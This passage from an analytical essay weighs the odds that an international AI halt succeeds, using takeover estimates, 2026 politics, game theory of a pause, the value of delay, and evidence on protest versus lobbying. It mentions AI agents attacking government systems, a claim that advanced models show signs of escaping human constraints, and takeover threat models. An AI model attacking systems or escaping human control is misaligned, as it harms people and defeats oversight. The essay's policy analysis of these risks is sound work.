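The 7.5% chance of a timely deal in the low case is well inside the authors' range, but they are much more optimistic about what happens afterwards. In the low case, a deal has a 21% chance of working, while the authors think humanity avoids a takeover in 70–81% of the worlds that adopt Plan A. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the six-step list counts a deal that collapses early as a failure, even though people might survive the collapse. The rest comes from the authors' greater optimism about verification and about AI systems that do alignment research. A sceptic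 can accept the authors' odds of a deal but reject their odds of survival, which matter just as much to the total.

Even these figures are rough. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if international cooperation bought ten years. He is also one of the five people behind the 2026 range, whose lowest estimate of takeover risk under Plan A is 19%. The two sets of estimates may rest on different assumptions about how well governments carry out the plan, but the gap is still a reason not to trust either to within ten points. The five also work together and have argued about the same scenarios for years, so their similar estimates are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

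### What 2026 changed

American politics moved towards some kind of slowdown during 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee later that month. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, and Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

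Any bill to halt AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Senators can easily introduce bills, and most never become law, so the Sanders bill is weak evidence that a halt is likely. Republican co-sponsors would be much better evidence, because a treaty would need votes from both parties.

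On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

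Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the method that both companies blamed in part for the summer's security incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous at the same measured level. The exchange is encouraging, because rivals don't usually argue in public about how to measure a restriction unless they take it somewhat seriously. But Altman and Brockman's limits would let AI pass human ability in stages, so their proposal is a managed slowdown, and neither company has yet made a binding commitment.

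China's position also looks more open than it did. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it does make it safer for Chinese officials to raise the subject.

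China also has a selfish reason to agree. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That makes Chinese interest in a deal more believable, but also gives American negotiators a reason to ask what China would give up in return. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July, before the essay appeared, that any major deal with China seemed unlikely.

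The September debate at the United Nations has less bearing on whether the two powers will agree, because the General Assembly can't bind its members to a halt and either country can veto a resolution in the Security Council. Such debates may matter more later, when the two governments need dozens of others to join.

Of the steps a halt requires, having enough time is the one that has become less likely. Kokotajlo told the senators that he saw about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China don't make their deal until 2029. By his estimate, a deal on that schedule would have about an even chance of coming too late to prevent that automation.

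A very good year for the politics of a halt could improve its prospects only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that the events of 2026 added ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first two steps and took ten from the third. The chance of a deal in time would rise from 7.5% to 9.6%, and the chance of success at all six steps from 1.6% to 2%.

### Whether a pause is irrational for states

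Some people think political will doesn't matter because no state could rationally keep to a pause. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would rather both hold back than both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

Carlsmith doubts that the race has this structure. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he imagines two countries, one of them yours. If your country races ahead alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that you shape the world afterwards. If the rival wins the race, the chance of extinction is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%, and the two countries compromise on the world that follows.

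The table treats this as a decision and shows what your country can expect. It assigns illustrative values of 100 to a world that your country leads, 75 to a compromise, 50 to a world that the rival leads and zero to extinction. It also assumes that the two countries are equally likely to win if both race.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **You race** | 50 | 35 |

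Your country does better to race if the rival races, but to hold back if the rival holds back, because racing would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk for too little gain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Holding back doesn't require generosity, only enough confidence in the other country. With these values, it is the better choice if your country thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Verification can provide that confidence, while a government that announces in advance that the other side is bound to cheat makes that confidence harder to build.

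The pessimistic argument still applies to some governments. If a government values a world led by its rival at less than about 11 on this scale, it sees losing as nearly as bad as extinction and should race even against a rival that holds back. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will also want to race, and Carlsmith notes that it may not want a deal under which everyone slows down. Whether a pause is rational therefore depends on what leaders believe about extinction and about each other, and campaigners and diplomats can influence both.

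Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has criticised Plan A, would dispute an earlier premise. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, because nobody can win a race whose prize is an AI the winner can't control. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right, but said his group talked about a race because officials in Washington already think in those terms.

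Past arms control efforts have failed at several of the six steps. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States wanted inspections in place before it destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and they never agreed. The leader and follower in AI could have the same dispute. The convention against biological weapons came into force but had no effective way to check compliance, and Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite it.

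Other agreements failed later. International inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left in 2018 under a new president. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. Neither deal collapsed because a hidden weapons project came to light. Better inspection of data centres would do little to stop a new president or a war over Taiwan from ending an AI halt.

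People tend to pick these cases because the agreements failed, so the cases can't show how often agreements fail. Kokotajlo prefers the precedent of the Second World War. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a shorter version of his 80,000 Hours interview, he describes how American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly during the war, although the two countries had been near enemies shortly before and the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project throughout. He expects a deal on AI to look more like that than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home.

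He also sees a stronger motive for restraint than in nuclear diplomacy, because a country's own AI could turn on it or help one person seize power there. Nuclear weapons hardly ever threaten the country that owns them, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. Even a country whose AI programme is winning therefore has reasons to restrain it. The wartime alliance, however, had a common enemy that everybody could see, and it broke down soon after that enemy surrendered.

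### What a few extra years buy

The six-step calculation counts a deal that collapses after three years as a failure, but Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help a lot. He expects that a large group of countries controlling AI chips could be fairly confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a world-ending system. He thinks those would be the most valuable years for alignment research.

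He is much less confident about a halt lasting decades, because chips are easier to control than ideas. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a leader's computing power could reach the level at which the leader paused in a little over two years, and one with 1% could reach it in about four and a half.

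The same arithmetic gives four years for a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss under Plan A, while the planners calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two estimates are for different targets, and a small hidden team would hardly keep up with a whole industry unless it could steal from legal projects. Carlsmith also worries about theft, because an international body can't approve an American company's next model without learning how it works, and some of its staff may pass the details to Beijing.

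Wei Dai doubts that short delays are worth much, for three reasons. Humanity may have to solve several problems to get a good future, and partial progress on all of them may leave at least one unsolved. Human enhancement would speed up the work only after each group of enhanced children had grown up. And the last piece of understanding people need to make good decisions about AI may be worth more than all the progress before it.

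Dai illustrates the first reason by supposing that the chance of solving one problem after *x* years of delay is *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). This chance starts at 50%, and each ten years of delay halves the remaining chance of failure. If survival requires solving four such independent problems, the chance of survival is *f*(*x*)⁴.

| Years of delay | Survival if one problem matters | Survival if four problems matter |
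|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 56% | 10% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, each year of delay adds less than the year before. With four, the first year adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and the eleventh adds 2.9, so the most valuable years come around the end of the first decade. Even with four problems, a two-year halt raises the chance of survival by about four points, which is a lot compared with what most projects in this field could achieve.

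The philosopher William MacAskill, who favours slowing down, gave Dai the opposite view. He thinks the value of a delay grows at most roughly logarithmically with its length, so stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year helps as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to arrange. He argues that most research yields its easiest gains first, and that a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise. Half a year of delay gives 23% of the benefit of ten years on a logarithmic curve that starts from six months, but under 4% on Dai's four-problem curve.

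Much of that difference comes from the speed of research rather than the number of problems. Dai's formula assumes that halving the remaining chance of failure takes ten years, so a short delay could not do much. If AI systems could do the research and halve that chance every year, a two-year halt would raise the chance of survival from 6% to 59%, even with four problems to solve. People who trust AI systems with alignment research should therefore value a short halt highly, if it comes when those systems are good enough to help. People who think, like Soares, that the systems would lead everyone to wrong answers have reason to want a halt lasting decades.

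Lifland's estimates fall in between. As Hamamoto reports them, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 25% if companies race and the gap between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over is about a year. It rises to 45% if domestic rules extend the gap to 18 months, and to 72% if Plan A extends it to six years. The first six months add 20 points, and the next four and a half years add 27. Time can't explain all of the gains, because Lifland also gives 40% to a plan under which the leading company slows down voluntarily, which adds only about a month. Most of those 15 extra points must come from the greater care such a company would take, and a law that imposed the same delay on reluctant companies might not produce that care.

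The shape of the curve affects what campaigners should ask for. On the one-problem curve, a two-year halt gives 6.5 points and a thirty-year halt gives 43.8, so the short halt is the better goal if it is more than about seven times as likely as the long one. On the four-problem curve, it has to be about eighteen times as likely. These thresholds assume that campaigners have to choose between the two. In practice, a short halt can lead to a longer one if it gives governments time to build trust and monitoring, or it can use up public patience if it produces no visible results.

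Greenblatt thought ten years of international cooperation offered the best prospects, but that most effort should go into situations with much less political support, because they are more likely to happen. For example, a leading company might have two to nine months to spend on safety, or a small team inside a company might get only a little computing power.

### When delay costs more than it gains

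Delay also has a downside, even if governments carry it out perfectly. Carlsmith puts the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75%, and the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks delay would easily achieve this for the first few years, but perhaps not for decades.

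Bostrom reached a stricter conclusion in 2026 by considering only people who are alive today. Once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, he would accept at most a few years of delay in most cases, even if the initial risk were 99%, because the acceptable delay depends on how quickly the risk falls. Carlsmith objects that the 2.5% annual risk of death that Bostrom assumes is too high, and that leaving out future people is a glaring moral omission. On Dai's curves, a year of delay stops being worth the 0.75% risk after roughly 20 years if one problem matters and roughly 40 if four do. Neither figure is a reason to oppose a halt now, but both are reasons to reject conditions for ending one that nobody could ever meet, such as a formal proof of safety.

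A badly designed halt could also do harm sooner. Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power, since an authority strong enough to restrain both the United States and China might be hard for anyone else to restrain. A single country that enforced a halt with superior weapons would be worse. A pause that only democracies obeyed could give authoritarian governments time to catch up. He is more hopeful, though still fairly pessimistic, about regulation within one country, which needs no new world authority. The regulator would not have to build AI itself, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them.

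Domestic rules could gain some time. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project proposed several in August 2026, including one that would let companies automate their research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo said that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%.

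He had guessed in Lawfare that research with a tenth of the computing power would be about three times slower. By that guess, cutting computing power to a fifth would make research about 2.2 times slower, or about three times slower on the steeper estimate that Davidson used. An intelligence explosion would then take two or three years instead of one. The extra one or two years would add 3 to 6 percentage points to the chance of survival on Dai's one-problem curve and 2 to 4 on the other curve. Congress could pass such a law without China's agreement, but American companies are only about six months ahead, so the law would gain the full one or two years only if Chinese companies also slowed down once they had less American work to copy.

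## Public protest or direct lobbying

Congress won't pass such a law, and no government will negotiate a halt, until enough politicians want to. Some campaigners organise the public so that politicians fear losing votes if they do nothing. Others meet legislators one at a time to explain the danger. Both groups are trying to raise *p*, the probability of a halt. Someone with a year to give has to decide which approach is more likely to raise it.

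### The protest groups

A Dutch software entrepreneur founded PauseAI, the best-known protest group, in 2023. According to its *Theory of Change*, the group wants to stop frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. An international agency would decide when stronger systems could go ahead, and any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. PauseAI generally leaves drafting treaties to MIRI. National chapters raise their own money, and the American one, run by Holly Elmore, is fully independent.

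PauseAI's British chapter has described its work in the most detail. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review by one of its organisers, the chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and none of its protests before 2025 drew 50 people. On 28 February 2026 it helped to organise a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at just over 300 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembered "thousands". Organisers seldom undercount their own marches, so the lower figure is probably right. About half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does.

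PauseAI UK puts little effort into persuading people that AI is dangerous, because it expects AI progress to do that. It sees its job as turning worry into political pressure, and describes two ways this might work. In the first, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each British constituency, write to their MPs and ask for meetings whenever Parliament discusses AI. The American sugar industry lobbies in a similar way when anyone threatens its subsidies. In the second, a serious but survivable accident frightens the country, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister has to open talks on a global pause.

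According to the review, attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, growing from 300 people to a march of a million would take nearly 12 doublings, or until the end of 2032. That is far too slow if forecasters are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the second scenario depends on the accident. PauseAI accepts this and argues that it has to build the capacity to use a sudden opportunity before one comes. In early 2026, it ran its first campaign across 12 national groups.

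In 2023, Elmore gave up a job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause. She argued that people worried about AI had put nearly all their effort into the "inside game", working within companies and governments, and had neglected pressure from outside. She thought social change usually needs both. She also thought even a few years' delay would be extremely valuable, since some experts expected disaster within five years. She was baffled by people who had resigned themselves to "dying with dignity" but quibbled over the details once a pause became a real possibility.

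Some of them told her why. One put the risk from misaligned AI nearer 5% than 95% and feared that heavy regulation would make a permanent dictatorship more likely. Another was pessimistic about survival but thought a badly designed law could still raise the chance of doom by ten percentage points. Elmore's argument is much more persuasive to someone who puts the chance of survival at 5%, because a bad law could lower that chance by at most five points.

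Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and is willing to break the law to get it. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. PauseAI protests only within the law and keeps its tone measured in the hope of appealing to people who have never been to a demonstration.

A third campaign, Stop the AI Race, only asks the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Nearly 200 people marched for this in San Francisco in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), and there was another march in July. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI but admired this demand. It suits a stag hunt like Carlsmith's.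 It is also easy to agree to, because a chief executive can always say that a competitor's promise isn't credible. Somebody would have to check those promises, so the campaign still depends on verification and governments.

### From a crowd to a vote

Protest is meant to work by making an issue more salient, meaning that more people have it in mind when they judge politicians. Politicians should then respond to the electoral pressure this creates.

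PauseAI points out that most people already want AI to slow down, and polls support this. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% said they would outlaw AI smarter than humans. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% were happy with fast, unregulated development. Groups that campaign on AI risk paid for both polls, and the questions made agreement easy, since few people will say they want an unsafe superintelligence. Support might be much lower if people were asked whether they would accept a treaty with China, foreign inspectors or a fall in their pension fund.

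Majority support has been common for years without producing a halt, so what is lacking is presumably salience. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) provides the best evidence that protest can increase it. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. The paper compares places where rain was equally likely that day but fell in only some of them. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, whereas a simple comparison of towns with large and small rallies would prove little because conservative towns would have had larger ones anyway.

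Where it stayed dry on the day of the protests, the local Tea Party movement was stronger afterwards and more people came to share its views. Republicans in those areas won more votes in the 2010 elections, and the areas' members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought in roughly 7 to 14 extra Republican votes. Nearby counties tend to have the same weather on a given day, so hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent comparisons. But the result is still much better evidence than a movement's own account of its success.

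If the same ratio somehow held in Britain, the 300 people who marched in London would have moved at most 4,200 votes, or between six and seven per constituency. The Tea Party also had a large political party ready to benefit from its anger, and it mostly wanted Congress to stop doing things. A halt has no such party behind it, and AI seems to have decided few votes in the 2026 midterms. Even a protest movement as strong as the Tea Party would directly affect only the first of the six steps to a successful halt, which is making American leaders want one. American voters can't remove the Chinese leadership, but they could help indirectly by making an American offer more believable in Beijing or by punishing a president who abandoned the deal.

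*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) reached a more mixed conclusion about Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties close to nonviolent protests. These protests drew sympathetic coverage, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters began the violence, newspaper coverage and politicians focused on crime and order. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate the effect of violent protests on that year's election. The violent protests probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide the election.

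The warning about violence applies more readily to AI protesters than the encouragement does. Civil rights marchers exposed cruelty that television viewers could see, whereas marchers against superintelligence are protesting something that hasn't happened, and the authorities have little reason to attack them. *You should come to the AI protest*, an invitation to the July march in San Francisco, reassured readers that police would escort them the entire way.

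### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, starts by writing to legislators its staff have never met and asking for a meeting. The staff explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask the legislator to support the campaign in public. Under the theory Andrea Miotti summarizes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), informed legislators would persuade their governments to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security. Those governments would pass their own bans, then form a coalition strong enough to negotiate a worldwide ban and enforce it with inspections and sanctions.

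*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of the results. Both writers belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI commented on their draft and is the source of most of the figures.

| | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who brief legislators | About 3 | 1 | About 1.2 |
| Period | 16 months to May 2026 | About 9 months | About 9 months |
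| Reported contacts | Over 160 meetings | 100 legislators | 18 members of Congress, and staff from over 90 offices |
| Reported results | 125 legislators signed a statement | Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence | None listed in the assessment |

In Britain, about 48.5% of the politicians who met with the campaign and didn't already support it signed afterwards. If there were 160 such meetings, they would account for at most about 78 signatures, so at least 40 or so people signed without one. This rate doesn't measure how persuasive the briefings are, because a politician who agrees to an hour on human extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. A better test would be to invite legislators in a random order and compare those already briefed with those still waiting.

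lgonza and the co-author call the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. They compare it with eight others, including Zero Hour, which signed up 192 MPs and 54 peers for a climate bill in five and a half years. But 32 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sit in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 divide almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in its first year. The record is still impressive for three people with no contacts and a subject most politicians had never considered. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency.

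The supporters have also endorsed something weaker than a halt. The statement says that superintelligence would endanger national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so someone who wanted only safety tests could sign it.

Other sources confirm several of ControlAI's later claims. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports more than 125 supporters, though Ahmed was interviewing Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, and Lord Hunt opened by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says that ControlAI drew up the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill would make developing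 superintelligence a crime, restrict work leading up to it, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

PauseAI also lobbies, and its influence is harder to check. PauseAI UK says it proposed a debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. Parallel Parliament (2025) shows that the MP Iqbal Mohamed opened such a debate on 10 December. More than 60 British politicians also signed the group's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by not giving a government institute early access to a model. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model a couple of months later. The letter may have embarrassed the company into doing so, but the *TIME* article that revealed the lapse may have done the same, or the institute may have asked again.

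In Canada, ControlAI's campaign now asks directly for a prohibition on superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Conservative, Bloc Québécois and independent MPs and several senators among the campaign's supporters, who want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement to ban it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified at the Canadian hearings, which shows how the groups divide the work. ControlAI brings politicians into the discussion, and MIRI can explain to them what a treaty would contain.

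### What a briefing can achieve

Lobbyists expect a few informed politicians to know what to do when a crisis makes others listen. This theory has had an early test in Britain. In March 2026, Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which resembles MIRI's off switch, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The summer's incidents followed: the break-in at Hugging Face, further attacks by AI agents on government systems, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

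Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Out-Law notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

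The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified inaction by saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build one and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer told Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*) that this overstated the law, because a developer who copies material without a licence risks a civil suit but has probably not committed a crime. Burnham has promised to seek a global code on AI, and the Commons scheduled its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

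The early steps worked much as ControlAI had planned, and it had supporters and a draft law ready when the crisis came. Breese traces the recent pressure on the government to Coxon and the hacking incidents, which would have alarmed MPs even without briefings. But alarmed MPs still needed a specific demand, which ControlAI had already written. ControlAI has so far failed at the later step of turning support from a group of backbenchers into a government decision.

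One reason may be that ControlAI briefs backbenchers while the industry meets ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry over about 15 months, and roughly one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to talk to companies that might invest, so this doesn't prove that industry dictates policy. ControlAI also says it has briefed the prime minister's office, but a minister who doesn't want to act can easily find an excuse.

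The January debate in the Lords shows another limit. Two of the first seven speakers called a moratorium the only hope or the only safe way forward. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's government would stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko had consulted colleagues at two research institutes and thought nobody could enforce one. Better briefings might address Tarassenko's objection, since MIRI and others have detailed plans for verification, but they can't remove the obstacle Neville-Jones described, because British peers don't decide US policy.

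Getting a hearing in Washington is harder. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Each request was randomly assigned to describe them only as local constituents or only as local donors. Senior officials, including members of Congress, were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors.

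ControlAI's American figures fit this pattern, since it has reached five times as many offices as members. The group now says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, which is less impressive if most of them are staff. Staff matter because they often write the laws and advise on votes, but an AI company with money for campaigns can expect to meet the member.

The experiment measured who came to the meeting, not what they did afterwards. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures, in which lobbying had no detectable effect on the legislators. Superintelligence could be an exception, because legislators probably have a settled opinion and a party line to follow on familiar subjects, while ControlAI says it often meets people who had never heard of the danger. That advantage will shrink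 as the subject becomes familiar and the parties take sides.

The number of first briefings is also limited. At ControlAI's reported pace, one full-time adviser reaches about 100 congressional offices a year, so five or six could visit all 535 within a year if every office agreed. After that, more advisers could only go back to the same people, so the first few lobbyists in a capital are much more valuable than the thirtieth. ControlAI's distribution of staff therefore looks odd, because a halt requires US agreement but the group has more than twice as many people briefing legislators in Britain as in the United States. It says it plans to expand in the United States. It had reason to start where it could get results, but what it learned about Britain's open and fairly informal Parliament may not apply to Congress.

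Neither protest nor lobbying reaches the Chinese government directly. ControlAI responds that a coalition of middle powers could put pressure on both China and the United States. It might make a deal easier to join and help to enforce it, but Britain, Canada and Germany have little to threaten either country with. It is more plausible that campaigners could change American policy and that American diplomacy could then influence China.

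### Disruption and violence

A disruptive wing, which sociologists call a radical flank, may help or hurt a movement that also has a polite wing. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, with or without a radical one. They supported the moderates more when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

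*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also felt closer to Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies didn't measurably change. Everyone surveyed lived through the same week, so other news could have caused part of the rise.

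By contrast, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in a series of experiments that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out. People thought the tactics immoral and stopped identifying with the protesters. The findings are compatible, because a group that blocks a road loses sympathy and a well-known moderate group may gain some of it if the public can tell the two apart.

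That condition is a problem for AI campaigners. Friends of the Earth had been famous for half a century by 2022, but few voters could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. The two names mean nearly the same thing, so voters may well blame both groups for what either does. The extra support in these studies also went to an organisation, whereas a halt needs support for a policy, and the M25 protests did not change policy support.

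Violence is a much greater risk than blocking a doorway. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and says the incident raised questions about the pitfalls of building an activist movement around AI safety. As with the 1968 riots in Wasow's study, an attack would shift the debate, in this case from the danger of AI to the danger of its critics. It would also give officials a respectable reason to cancel meetings with anyone who uses similar language, and could make AI companies more secretive when campaigners want inspectors inside them.

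The movement can't stop every desperate person who believes that AI will kill everyone, but its leaders can reduce the risk of violence by expelling people who talk about it and telling the police when a threat seems real. Leaders should also be careful about saying both that disaster is certain within two years and that peaceful campaigning is useless, because together those claims make up most of an argument for violence, even if the speaker doesn't intend one.

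### Using both

The groups already mix the two methods. PauseAI trains its protesters to lobby, which *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* praises, and ControlAI asks the public to write to politicians. In Britain, supporters sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which directly won perhaps 5 to 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. But the emails cost ControlAI almost nothing, and they may also help indirectly, by getting an office to accept a meeting or by reassuring an MP that voters care.

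Protests can push politicians towards the wrong law, because people who march against AI have many different complaints. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise likes AI, and who felt uneasy marching in London beside people worried about deepfakes, jobs and water. A politician could satisfy much of that crowd with a law on deepfakes. ControlAI won't support moratoriums on new data centres, because they don't prevent superintelligence. Someone persuaded by Davidson's argument about stockpiles of chips would see more value in moratoriums, but that disagreement is much too technical to explain on a placard.

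Briefing politicians without public pressure has the opposite weakness, as Narayan's reply suggests. Ministers can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still do nothing, because voters won't punish them for inaction. Suppose, for illustration, that after a serious accident a government has a 2% chance of seeking a halt if nobody has prepared, 5% if campaigners have either briefed its legislators or organised the public, and 15% if they have done both. On these figures, whichever effort comes first adds three percentage points and the other then adds ten, so a movement that has only lobbyists would do better to assign its next recruit to organising the public.

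The most relevant precedent is the Big Ask, the campaign for a British climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, over 100 organisations joined a coalition, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. lgonza and a co-author selected this campaign partly because it succeeded. It employed at least 120 people, the public had known about the issue for years, and the proposed law would bind only Britain. Still, none of the campaigns on their list that relied on lobbying or protest alone produced a comparable law.

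Which role a person should take on depends mostly on where they live and what they are good at. The ability to get meetings with members of Congress is rare, and few people are using it for this purpose. Someone in a town with no local group can start one without taking anyone's place. Employees of AI companies have a third option. By marching with colleagues, they can send politicians a message that neither lobbyists nor ordinary protesters can. The invitation to the July march suggested that nervous employees agree to go only if enough of their co-workers did, so that no one person would become the focus of news coverage.

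## How funders treat halt advocacy and its rivals

Volunteers can run a local protest group, but lobbyists and researchers need salaries, and a few rich donors supply much of the money for work on AI risk. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given more than $8 billion in grants since 2014, including grants for global health and animal welfare, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

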